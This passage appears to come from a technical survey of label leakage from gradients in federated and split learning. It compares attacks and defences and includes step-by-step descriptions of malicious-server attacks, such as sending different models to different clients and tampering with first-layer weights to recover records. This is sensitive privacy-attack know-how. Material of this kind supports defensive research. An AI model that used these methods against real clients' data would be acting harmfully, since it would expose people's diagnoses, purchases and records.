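The guarantee covers only the summing of the updates, which clients compute from a model the server sends. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a dishonest server can exploit this by sending different clients different versions of the model. It can make every client except a chosen one contribute nothing, so the sum equals that client's update. The attack works for any number of clients and any secure aggregation protocol, even a perfect one. They conclude that secure aggregation gives a "false sense of security" against such a server.

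Wang and colleagues designed an attack to recover labels. Using altered versions of the model, their server recovered the exact label counts of every client in the round with 100% accuracy on five image datasets with 2 to 1,000 classes. By default, each round had five clients with 64 examples each, and larger batches didn't change the accuracy. The attack works for at most one more client than the last layer has features, which allows several hundred clients in common networks.

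Du and colleagues expected clients to notice tampering easily. But a client that looks only at its own gradient might see nothing odd, because the gradients in the attack of Wang and colleagues had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 with normal ones. A client that tried the received model on its own examples before training should notice that the model had stopped classifying them.

Checking that all clients received the same model takes less overhead. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, describes a defence that adds no overhead, in which each client mixes a fingerprint of the model it received into its random masks. The masks cancel if all clients received the same model, and otherwise the server gets noise. A server that sends everyone the same altered model would pass the check, but it could no longer use differences between the models to tell the clients apart.

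### Eavesdroppers and other clients

The server isn't the only observer. In the attack of Shrikanth and colleagues, a client worked out the average update from two successive global models. None of these protections prevents this, because the clients need the new model to continue training. The table shows what each observer can see of the clients' updates if nobody colludes:

| Protection | Honest-but-curious server | Server that alters the model | Eavesdropper on one upload | Another client |
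|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer encrypted | the other layers' gradients | the other layers' gradients | the other layers' gradients | the average update |
| Everything encrypted | encrypted numbers | encrypted numbers | encrypted numbers | the average update |
| Secure aggregation | the sum | possibly one client's update | masked numbers | the average update |

Full encryption therefore keeps out the server and the eavesdropper, but a curious client can still learn as much as before. If all clients share one key, a client that intercepts another's upload can even decrypt it. Saengtong and colleagues rule this out by assuming secure connections and honest clients. That assumption is plausible for a few hospitals or banks, but much less so for millions of phones.

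Full encryption is practical for small groups, but these are also the groups in which averaging hides the least. With three hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution and learn the combined update of the other two. With two, each can recover the other's last-layer gradient exactly, so the label counts are as exposed as they would be without encryption.

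## Adding noise, compressing gradients and randomising labels

Encryption and secure aggregation restrict who can read a gradient. A client can also alter the gradient before sending it, which protects it from every observer, including the other hospital in a federation of two. But the model then trains on altered gradients and may learn less well.

### What each change does to the formula

The example with features (1, 0, 2) and true class 2 had the bias gradient (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Adding noise, compressing gradients and randomising labels each change it differently.

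*Noise* is a random number added to every entry, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, the entry for class 3 turns negative in about 18% of draws, so an observer who lists every negative entry will sometimes list a wrong class. But the entry for class 2 is more than seven standard deviations below zero and practically always stays the lowest.

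*Clipping* shrinks a gradient whose length exceeds a bound β by multiplying all its entries by the same number. The example's twelve-entry gradient has length 2.48, so clipping at β = 1 multiplies it by 0.40 and the bias gradient becomes (0.269, −0.305, 0.036). The signs and the order stay the same, so clipping alone doesn't hide the label. But it makes added noise more effective, because the true class's entry is now only three standard deviations below zero. Clipping also distorts the estimated label counts, because the counting identity holds only at the gradient's original scale. For the earlier batch of eight with counts (4, 1, 2, 1), multiplying the bias gradient by 0.40 changes the estimates to (2.8, 1.6, 2, 1.6).

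*Pruning* sets the smallest entries to zero. Pruning 80% of the example's gradient leaves about two entries, −1.510 and 1.330, and the negative one is in the true class's row.

*Sending only signs* replaces each entry with +1 or −1, or 0 if it was zero. The bias gradient becomes (1, −1, 1), and the label is as easy to read from it as before. For one example, iDLG's inner-product rule also still works, because the rows of the weight gradient are still multiples of one another. The method does remove the sizes of the entries, which carried the information about label counts.

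The client *randomises the label* before computing anything. If it replaces class 2 with class 3, the bias gradient becomes (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). The observer's arithmetic is still correct, but it returns class 3.

### Two tests of pruning

Wainakh and colleagues tested noise, clipping and pruning against LLG, their attack, which counts labels using the row sums of the last layer's gradient. They attacked a single upload from an untrained network, using unbalanced batches of handwritten digits and assuming the observer had auxiliary data. They also trained a model under each protection to measure how much accuracy it lost. The FedAvg clients took ten steps per upload.

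| Protection | Model accuracy, FedSGD | Model accuracy, FedAvg | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.3% | 94.5% | |
| noise, σ = 0.1 | 89.9% | 91.4% | still better than guessing |
| noise, σ = 1 | at most 10.1% | at most 13.5% | still better than guessing |
| clipping at 1, noise σ = 0.1 | at most 52.4% | 52.5% | fails in larger batches (over 16 for FedSGD) |
| pruning 40% | 93.7% | 91.6% | fails under FedAvg from batches of 8 |
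| pruning 80% | 91.9% | 89.3% | fails from batches of 4 (FedSGD) or at any size (FedAvg) |

Noise alone was a poor defence. With σ = 1 the model was about as accurate as a random guess among ten digits, and the attack still beat guessing. Noise also interfered less with the attack as batches grew. Wainakh and colleagues attribute this to the classes absent from a batch, whose row sums are close to zero, so noise easily changes their sign. A large batch contains nearly every digit, so few rows are close to zero. Adding clipping stopped the attack in larger batches but lowered the model's accuracy by about 40 points. They therefore recommend pruning, which lowered accuracy by between one and five points at a pruning rate of 80%.

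Dang and colleagues got a very different result with RLG, which finds the set of labels by factoring the last layer's weight gradient. They tested it on single recordings with an untrained speech recogniser, and on batches of 10 pictures with the pretrained image classifier EfficientNetB0:

| Change to the gradient | Speech: exactly the right set | Pictures: exactly the right set | Pictures: share of labels found |
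|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| pruning 50% | 88.1% | 17% | 84.3% |
| pruning 90% | 86.6% | 0% | 29.4% |
| signs only | 10.4% | 0% | 100%, among about 1,000 classes returned |

Pruning 80% of the gradient stopped LLG, yet pruning 90% barely affected RLG on speech. The number of classes probably explains most of the difference. The digit classifier has ten rows, so 20% of its last-layer gradient is only two rows' worth of entries, too few for a batch with four different digits. The speech recogniser has 16,000 rows, and a recording of up to 50 characters uses a few dozen at most. An untrained recogniser gives every word piece a probability of about 1/16,000, so the rows for the spoken pieces are thousands of times larger than the rest. Pruning 90% keeps 1,600 rows' worth of entries and mostly deletes numbers that were already close to zero. Dang and colleagues likewise suggest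 that the speech gradient was sparse to begin with.

This explanation fits the image results less well. Ten labels among 1,000 classes should survive 90% pruning, but RLG recovered fewer than a third of them. The image classifier was already trained, however, and a picture it classifies correctly produces only a small row. Pruning probably deleted those rows and kept the ones from misclassified pictures. The attacks also have different goals, since LLG has to recover how often each label occurs, which depends on the sizes of the entries, while RLG only has to recover which labels occur.

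So 80% pruning protects labels reasonably well when a batch contains many of the possible classes, but poorly for a single example, where the true class has the largest row, and for language or speech models with thousands of classes. In the version that Wainakh and colleagues used, clients also save the entries they prune, add them up over several rounds and send them once they are large enough, which keeps the model accurate. An observer who follows a client for many rounds therefore receives much of the missing information later, and a test on one upload can't detect this.

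Sending only the signs of the gradient also protects labels less than the RLG result suggests. Taking signs defeats RLG because the attack needs the gradient to be an exact product of residuals and features. But a negative entry in the bias gradient proves that a class is present, and the client still sends that sign. Dang and colleagues pruned and quantised only the weight gradient and tested only RLG, so their figures don't cover this simpler rule. A client that relies on signs should at least leave out the bias gradient.

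Some newer noise defences are designed mainly to protect the input. Wang, Hugh and Li (2024), in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, add noise to each layer in proportion to the spread of its weights, and add it less often as a client's local steps go on. They argue that image reconstruction is a limited threat in real federated systems, where clients take many steps on models that are often pretrained. They also expect label recovery to become less accurate when a client's examples have only a few distinct labels. The older methods do become less accurate, but RLU, which simulates the client's training, did slightly better on such clients. An untrained classifier has a large residual even when its weights have a narrow spread, so the spread is a doubtful guide to how much noise is needed to protect the labels.

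### Marvell: noise along the line between the classes

In split learning, the label holder can choose the noise separately for each user's row. Li and colleagues first considered *isotropic* noise, which is equally strong in every direction. They found that it works reasonably well against the attack that uses the rows' lengths but poorly against the one that uses their directions.

The two classes' gradient rows point in opposite directions along roughly one line, so only noise along this line can mix them. In Li and colleagues' test on skin-lesion photographs, each row had 1,600 numbers, so isotropic noise puts only 1/1,600 of its variance on the line. Even when the total variance was more than twenty times the squared length of the batch's longest row, the leak AUC of the direction attack stayed above 0.9, where 1 means perfect separation. At twenty times, the noise's standard deviation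 along the line is only about a ninth of that row's length.

Their method, *Marvell*, looks for the noise that does most to hinder the best possible attacker. It gives positive and negative rows separate noise distributions and tries to make the noisy rows of the two classes look alike. To measure the difference, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Li and colleagues prove that if the divergences in both directions add up to at most ε, with ε below 4, then no way of scoring the rows can have a leak AUC above

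1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

Here ε bounds a divergence and is not the ε of differential privacy. The upper bound on leak AUC is 0.5 at ε = 0, equivalent to guessing, and rises to 0.875 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 4. To guarantee a leak AUC of at most 0.6, ε must be about 0.045.

Infinite noise would make the divergence zero and training impossible, so Marvell minimises the divergence for a fixed noise budget. The budget is s times the squared distance between the average positive row and the average negative row, so it grows and shrinks with the gradients. If the rows of each class follow a normal distribution, the best noise has one part along the line between the two averages and one part equal in all directions. The label holder then only has to solve for four numbers.

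Suppose, for simplicity, that every row sits at its class average and that all the noise goes along the line. With s = 4, the noise has a standard deviation twice the distance between the averages. The two divergences add up to 1/4, and the bound is 0.72. In the experiments, Marvell did better than this bound. At s = 4, both attacks had a leak AUC of about 0.5, and the gradients at the platform's first layer no longer leaked the labels either. Across more than twenty training runs per method and dataset, Marvell almost always kept the joint model more accurate than isotropic noise did for the same leak AUC.

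A simpler method by the same researchers randomly stretches or flips each row along its own direction, so that every row has the same expected squared length as the longest one in the batch. It performed about as well as Marvell and sometimes better, but it has no adjustable setting and no supporting proof.

Marvell's guarantee also has limits. It covers only two classes, relies on the normal distribution and treats each row separately. Training usually passes over the data many times, so an attacker could collect a user's noisy rows from different passes and try to average out the noise. Li and colleagues leave open whether this would work, because the model changes between passes. They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about individual users beyond the rows. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested an attack that trains a stand-in for the label holder's network. They found gradient noise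 a reasonable defence on simple datasets, but on complex ones it reduced accuracy too much for the privacy it gave.

### Randomised response and label differential privacy

The alternative is to randomise the labels. *Label differential privacy* makes precise how much this protects them. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for the label of one example. A randomised procedure M satisfies label differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

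Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0, the output can't depend on any single label. At ε = 2, changing one label can make an output at most 7.4 times as likely. Ordinary differential privacy gives the same kind of guarantee for a whole example, including its features.

*Randomised response* is the simplest way to achieve this. With K classes, the client keeps the true label with probability

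e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. With 10 classes and ε = 2, this is 7.389 / 16.389 = 0.451. Each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of 1 / 16.389 = 0.061. The true label is 7.389 times as likely as any wrong one, which is exactly the limit.

A client in federated learning can randomise its labels once and then train as usual. The gradients depend on the true labels only through the randomised ones, so the guarantee holds for every attack on the last layer and for any number of rounds. iDLG would still recover the randomised label with 100% accuracy, but that label would differ from the true one 55% of the time. Drawing a new random label each round would expose the true label, because over 20 draws it would turn up about nine times and each wrong label about once.

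Training on labels that are mostly wrong lowers accuracy, and the drop grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and ε = 2, randomised response keeps the true label only 0.7% of the time. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021), by Ghazi and colleagues, reduces the drop by using prior knowledge about which labels are likely. For each example, the method considers only the k most probable classes. If the true label is among them, it applies randomised response to those k, and otherwise it picks one of them at random. It chooses the k that gives the best chance of returning the true label. Suppose two of ten classes have a prior probability of 45% each and the other eight share the remaining 10%. With ε = 2 and k = 2, the method returns the true label with probability 0.9 × 0.881 = 0.79, compared with 0.451 for randomised response over all ten classes, but it never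 returns any of the eight rare classes.

*RPWithPrior* (2026) extends the idea to numerical labels, such as a price or a blood pressure. It uses the prior to find the best interval for the random answers. If the prior is unknown, the method estimates it from a histogram with added noise.

### What the guarantee bounds

Seeing a label after randomised response can raise an observer's odds of one class over another by a factor of at most e^ε. If all ten classes seemed equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees "class 7" at ε = 2 gives class 7 a probability of 45%. But if a patient's scan already made a disease 99% likely, the randomised label could raise that to at most 99.9%. The guarantee limits only what the label adds, so it doesn't protect a diagnosis the observer can already infer from the scan.

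Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, observe that people can train a model with label differential privacy, run it on the training features and recover the private labels with high accuracy. They argue that this is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how much better an attacker can do than the *Bayes classifier*, the best possible prediction from the features alone. At ε = 0 the attacker has no advantage over the Bayes classifier, but that classifier may itself be very accurate.

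How much protection is left thus depends on the task. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes *inference*, where the features fully determine the label, from *prediction*, where the outcome is uncertain. Labelling a picture of a handwritten 7 is inference, so hiding the label from someone who has the picture is pointless. Protecting only the label makes sense for prediction, such as whether a user will buy a product. The distinction matters directly in split learning, where the platform has the users' features. A federated server doesn't have the features, but it may be able to reconstruct them from the other gradients. With a language model, randomising the labels protects little because the same words are also the input.

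The guarantee also covers one label at a time. Suppose a client has 1,000 examples, all of class 1, and randomises their labels with ε = 2. On average, 451 keep class 1 and every other class gets 61. An observer who recovers these counts can subtract 61 and divide by 0.390, the difference between the probabilities 0.451 and 0.061, to estimate about 1,000 examples for class 1 and about 0 for each other class. The typical error for class 1 is about 40. The observer can't be certain of any single label from its randomised version, but can closely estimate the client's mix of classes. A clinic that treats one disease could not hide this by randomising its labels.

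A defence with a weak formal guarantee can also protect strongly against a particular attack. Wainakh and colleagues estimated an ordinary differential privacy parameter of about 11.5 for their clipped and noisy training over 100 rounds. Since e^11.5 is roughly 100,000, this guarantees almost nothing. The strictest clipping still stopped LLG, but a better attack might succeed.

### Whether differential privacy applies to split learning

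Li and colleagues rejected differential privacy for split learning as "inapplicable for this problem". They argue that differential privacy hides whether an example contributed to an aggregate, such as an averaged gradient. In split learning, the two parties have matched their records and the platform picks the batch, so whether an example took part isn't secret. Each user also gets a separate row, so there is no aggregate. They say label differential privacy isn't directly applicable for the same reasons.

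The answer came within a year in *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), four of whose five authors had also worked on Marvell. The paper applies the definition to the *transcript*, meaning all the messages that the parties exchange. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ in one label. The guarantee limits only what the messages reveal about each person's label, so the platform may still know exactly who is in the batch.

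To work out where the noise should go, they imagine an attacker who knows the label holder's network. For each user, this attacker computes the row that the label 0 would produce, g₀, and the row for the label 1, g₁, and picks whichever is closer to the row it received. Only noise along the line from g₀ to g₁ can change the answer. Their method, TPSL, therefore sends

true row + u × (other label's row − true row)

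where u is a random number. If u comes from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε, the row satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε. The alternative is to set u to 1 with some probability and to 0 otherwise, which sends the other label's row now and then. This is randomised response.

The two versions are so similar because, with two classes, the true row is (p − y)w, where w = ∂z/∂h, and the two labels' rows differ by exactly w. Adding noise along the line through them therefore has the same effect as adding it to y. For a buyer (y = 1) with p = 0.1, the true row is −0.9w and the other is 0.1w. With u = 0.3, the platform receives −0.6w, as if the label had been 0.7.

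As Li and colleagues pointed out, nobody can average the rows, so each row needs its own noise. But if training uses each example only once, a changed label directly affects only one row and one update of the label holder's network. Yang and colleagues prove that the privacy loss then doesn't grow with the number of batches. If training passes over the data several times, the label holder stores each example's u and reuses it, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging over many passes. This answers, for TPSL, the question that Marvell left open.

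Yang and colleagues tested this on the advertising dataset Avazu. The leak AUCs are for the attacker who knows the upper layers and for the one who looks only at the rows' lengths:

| Protection | Joint model's test AUC | Leak AUC, upper layers known | Leak AUC, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Laplace, ε = 10 | 0.752 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.578 |
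| randomised response, ε = 1 | 0.734 | 0.779 | 0.481 |
| Laplace, ε = 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.493 |
| randomised response, ε = 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.527 | 0.500 |

At ε = 10 the guarantee is useless in practice, and at ε = 0.1 the model is much less useful. Laplace noise with ε = 1 is a decent compromise. The length attack makes this setting look safer than it is, since an attacker who knows the upper layers does considerably better. Isotropic noise did about as well as Laplace noise on this measure, but it has no comparable guarantee. The TPSL paper doesn't compare TPSL with Marvell.

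Randomised response at ε = 1 keeps a two-class label with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. The leak AUC on Criteo, a second advertising dataset, was also 0.731. The higher AUC on Avazu may come from the users' features, which affect the attacker's score but which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Later researchers have mostly sided with Yang and colleagues. *Defending Label Inference Attacks in Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) lists the label differential privacy of Ghazi and colleagues among the protections for split learning, and newer defences routinely use differential privacy as a baseline. The original objection still holds for ordinary differential privacy as a way to hide who took part, but it doesn't hold for labels. Yang and colleagues leave open whether there is a general way to turn any training method with label differential privacy into a split-learning protocol that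 protects the transcript.

### Fake labels and substitute gradients

Other defences change the labels without a formal guarantee and aim to keep more accuracy. *Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SecDT, which gives each class several fake classes. With two real classes and eight fake ones, four of the fake classes stand for "bought" and four for "not bought". Before training, the label holder assigns each buyer one of the four "bought" classes at random and keeps the assignments secret. The network learns to predict all eight fake classes. To predict a real class, the label holder adds up the probabilities of the four fake classes that stand for each real one.

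The rows now point in up to eight directions instead of two opposite ones, which weakens the direction attack. SecDT also rescales all the rows in a batch to the same length, which removes the differences that the length attack relies on. On Criteo, it reduced the leak AUC to 0.52 for the length attack and 0.56 for the direction attack, while the joint model kept a test AUC of about 0.77. Without adding up the probabilities, the test AUC fell to about 0.6. Training took about 11% longer. The attack of Fu and colleagues, which trains new layers on top of the attacker's own network, had a higher leak AUC of 0.63 and weakened only when the number of fake classes reached about 20.

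SecDT depends on keeping the list secret. An attacker could sort the rows into eight clusters and use a few labelled examples to find out which side each cluster belongs to. In tests of SecDT, clustering often revealed the number of fake classes, and adding random noise to the labels made correct guesses rare. This noise starts to hurt the joint model at a level of about 0.5. Even without guessing the number correctly, however, an attacker who splits the rows into too many clusters could still label them with enough labelled examples. Randomised response doesn't have this weakness, since even an observer who recovers the randomised label exactly remains uncertain about the real one.

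*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures against the attacks of Fu and colleagues. The label holder replaces the one-hot labels with softer ones from a slowly updated copy of the model, keeping only the most probable classes. It also replaces each gradient with a random one that has similar statistics, and checks the gradients' lengths for signs that another party is manipulating its own training. Yan and colleagues report that this cuts the success of all three kinds of attack by 30% to 60%.

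According to the text, the substitute gradients should point in a similar direction to the real ones, but the printed acceptance rule favours low similarity. The label holder also rearranges the random numbers to match the order of the real gradient's entries. If the lowest random number ends up where the lowest real one was, an attacker who receives logit gradients can still find the class with the lowest entry. Most of the protection against this attack must then come from the softer labels.

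Adding noise to gradients and compressing them both worked poorly against the label enumeration attack of Jiang and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because the attack barely uses gradients. The attacker sorts its own records into clusters and uses a gradient only to decide which cluster has which label. In a two-class test by Jiang and colleagues, the right assignment matched the gradient far better than the wrong one. A secret table that swaps the class names worked better as a defence, though they say it only partly reduces the attack's effect.

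Liu and colleagues combined five protections with a cut closer to the input, which leaves more layers with the label holder. Three were noise, clipping and compression. The other two changed the labels, one by training on soft fake labels and the other by adding extra label dimensions and noise, much like SecDT. All five worked better when the label holder had more layers. The attacks used the outputs of the lower network, so it remains open whether an earlier cut also makes noise on the gradient rows more effective.

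## What recovered labels are worth to an observer

Every protection reduces accuracy or uses more bandwidth or computing time, so it matters how much harm a recovered label can do. The label may itself be private, like a diagnosis or a purchase. It may also help the observer reconstruct the input, which can be more harmful than revealing the label. For example, few people would mind an observer learning that one of their photos shows a dog, but many would object to the observer seeing the photo.

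### How a known label helps reconstruct the input

Attacks such as Deep Leakage from Gradients adjust a dummy example until its gradient matches the shared one. With the wrong label, a match can be impossible. In the worked example, the bias gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). If the dummy's label is class 1, the first entry of its bias gradient is a probability minus 1, which is negative for every input and so can never reach 0.665. The search can then only distort the input to reduce the mismatch in the rest of the gradient. Searching for the label as well avoids this problem, but every change in the provisional label also changes which input fits best.

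Guessing the labels is harder for a batch. Eight pictures from ten classes can have 24,310 different sets of label counts, but an observer who has recovered the counts only needs to search with one of them. The observer can assign those labels to the dummy pictures in any order, because the order doesn't change the average gradient.

This partly answers an objection by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, that the label methods they examined could not tell how many images in a batch shared a label, or which ones. LLG, iLRG and RLU now estimate the counts, and the attack doesn't need to know which image has which label. Huang and colleagues also reconstructed 16 small photographs with and without the true labels, and the pictures were visibly worse without them. The attack also used the exact mean and variance of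 the batch inside the network, which clients don't have to share. Without these statistics, a single large photograph came out unrecognisable.

In *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning*, Ma and colleagues found that the labels iLRG recovers improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of existing reconstruction attacks by 6 to 7 decibels on MNIST and CIFAR-100. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error, so the labels cut the squared error to between a quarter and a fifth of what it was without them.

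Geng and colleagues report a larger difference for batches with repeated labels. In one such test, their attack reached 18.3 decibels, compared with 5.2 for GradInversion, the attack by Yin and colleagues. GradInversion's label rule returns each class only once, so it gets repeated labels wrong. But the two attacks differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### Speech transcripts

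In speech recognition the labels are the words, so recovering them in the right order is already a serious leak. Dang and colleagues used RLG to find which word pieces occurred in a recording, then searched for their order by matching gradients. Knowing the set of word pieces narrows the search at each position from all 16,000 to a handful, and reduces the average number of variables from about 130,000 to 20,000.

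They tried this on the same recordings on which they had tested RLG:

| Search | Runs per recording | Transcripts exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| without the set of word pieces | 1 | 1.8% |
| with the set | 1 | 51.9% |
| with the set | up to 5, keeping the best match | 97.5% |

The rise from 1.8% to 97.5% reflects both the label set and the repeated runs, because Dang and colleagues repeated the search only with the set. The fair comparison is between 1.8% and 51.9%. Repeating the search is still realistic, since an attacker can choose the best run by comparing gradients, without knowing the transcript. Each run took between ten minutes and an hour on one graphics processor.

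The search didn't use a language model to favour plausible sentences, so it should also work on unusual word combinations such as passwords. It was less successful on models with more training, but in a smaller test with 56 recordings, about 40% of the transcripts were still exactly right at later stages of training.

### Tests under realistic conditions

Most of these gains come from one gradient and a small batch. Du and colleagues tested how well image reconstruction works when the client trains more normally. They varied the number of local steps, batch size, resolution, image content, training stage, network and processing of the gradient before upload. They scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, and treated images scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

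Local steps had a strong effect. Here are the scores for an attack that searches directly for the pixels, when the client trains on all its pictures at every step:

| Steps before upload | CIFAR-10, 4 pictures | CIFAR-100, 8 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

When the client split its data into small batches, reconstruction failed after three to six batches, and telling the attacker the client's training settings barely helped. Even with a single training step, the attacks worked well only for pictures smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Reconstructions of larger pictures lost the details that matter most for privacy. A reconstructed clock, for example, had the right outline but didn't show the time.

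These doubts are about inputs, and the limits Du and colleagues found don't carry over to labels. A batch of 64 colour pictures at 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, but with ten classes it has only ten label counts. Du and colleagues note that most reconstruction attacks assume the labels are known or that the server can infer them beforehand.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, also assume that the attacker has the labels. They found that training for several local steps resists gradient-matching attacks on its own. They recommend larger batches, several local steps and checking the received model for tampering, and say that users who follow this advice needn't worry about current attacks. That may be reasonable for pictures, but it's too reassuring for labels. RLU, for example, still recovered most labels after ten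 local steps.

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, are more sceptical because they also doubt label recovery. They ran nine attacks in simulated federations, varying the number of clients, the batch size, the number of passes over the local data, the images and the network. Even in the easier settings, with 100 clients holding about 500 pictures each, most attacks produced unrecognisable images. They blame this mainly on wrong label counts and conclude that label inference hasn't worked well with several local passes and batches larger than about 50.

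One of the nine, DLF, was designed for clients that take several steps. It estimates the label counts by assuming that the average predictions change linearly between the model the server sent and the one it got back. In the tests it worked only with a learning rate of 0.004, and the counting code failed at 0.1.

But Zhu, Huang and Xie's evidence about labels is indirect, because they judged the attacks by the reconstructed pictures and did not report how many labels each one recovered. They discuss iLRG and RLU but did not include either among the nine attacks they tested. Wrong labels also can't be the only reason that local steps protect the pictures, because Guo and colleagues found that they do even when the attacker has the right labels. Zhu, Huang and Xie's criticism of RLU is fair, though. RLU assumes that the client uses the same batch at every step, which real clients usually don't,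 so its score after ten steps is probably optimistic.

There were exceptions. DLF recovered clear images with 1,000 clients, about 50 images per client and a simple fully connected network. Robbing the Fed, an attack in which the server adds an extra block to the model, also worked well in most settings, but the block kept the model from learning properly.

Another attack, GGL, searches for inputs to a pretrained image generator. Its pictures looked better when clients had more data, although that should make reconstruction harder. When Zhu, Huang and Xie replaced the generator with an untrained one, the clear pictures disappeared. Those pictures had come mostly from the generator's own training data, so a convincing reconstruction may not match any picture the client has.

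### Reconstructions that the attacker can check

This is a bigger problem with tables of numbers, because a wrong record of someone's age, working hours and income can look as plausible as a right one. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, a paper from April 2026, describe an attack that can certify its own results. The server chooses the weights of the model's first layer, which must be fully connected with ReLU activations. The attack then works as follows:

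1. Each neuron responds only to records on one side of a flat boundary. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries are parallel and cut the client's data into slices.
2. For each neuron, the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which gives a weighted mixture of the records that activated it.
3. An algebraic test shows whether a slice contains exactly one record.
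4. If it does, the server calculates that record's features exactly, then finds its label with a short search. It cuts the other slices again in the next round.

This attack recovers the features first and then the label, so it doesn't depend on label recovery. It also recovers numerical targets such as income. Diana and colleagues report recovering records and targets exactly from large batches of tabular data, where earlier attacks either failed or gave no way to tell which results were correct.

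The attack needs a server that tampers with the weights, clients that use them without checking, and a single gradient step on all the client's data in each round. A client that looked at the first layer could notice many neurons with identical weights. An honest-but-curious server can't use this method, but negative entries in the last-layer bias gradient already prove that the corresponding labels are present.

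### When a label count reveals little

The harm from a recovered count depends on what the observer would have guessed without it. If 500 of a client's 5,000 pictures show a 7, the chance that any particular picture shows a 7 is 10%. A server that assumed an even mix of ten digits would already have estimated 10%. If the exact count were 512, the difference would be due to chance, and the server would learn nothing interesting about the client from it.

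Knowing that a label was present can be equally uninformative. The gradient of a next-word model may reveal that a user typed "the", which practically every user does. The name of a medicine would be more informative, because far fewer users type it.

A count of the recovered labels adds little if the observer already knows the totals. For example, an advertising platform that charges for each conversion knows roughly how many purchases there were. The harm in that case comes from the platform learning which users bought the product.

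Suppose a patient's phone holds eight examples, all with a diagnosis that only one patient in a thousand has. An untrained classifier with 100 classes gives the disease a probability of about 0.01, so the disease's entry in the bias gradient is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The number of examples with the disease must be greater than 8 × 0.99 = 7.92, so all eight have it. The observer's estimate of the probability that each example has the disease rises from 0.1% to 100%, and the calculation requires only the gradient and the batch size. If a hospital has 3 such patients among 3,000, the same kind of attack gives a rate of 0.1%, which the observer already expected.

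Training might not protect a patient with a rare disease much. Gradients usually shrink as a classifier improves, but a classifier that has seen few examples of the disease will probably keep giving it a low probability. The residual for that label then stays close to −1, while the residuals for common classes shrink.

The patient's diagnosis is easier to recover than the pictures. Guo and colleagues found that pictures are harder to reconstruct when many in a batch share a label, because their gradients are more alike. So a client whose examples all belong to one class may be among the hardest targets for image reconstruction and among the easiest for label recovery.

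### Evidence from deployed systems

Two groups, Du and colleagues and Zhu, Huang and Xie, set out to measure the threat to practical systems, but both used public images and simulated clients. Neither group reports anyone using such an attack on a deployed system. Suliman and Leith came closer to a practical system by using the real Gboard model, but they ran the training themselves and didn't collect real users' updates.

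The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has read labels from gradients. An honest-but-curious server only analyses gradients that it receives anyway, and Du and colleagues point out that the client remains unaware. People outside the organisation running the server would normally be unable to tell whether it had read the labels.
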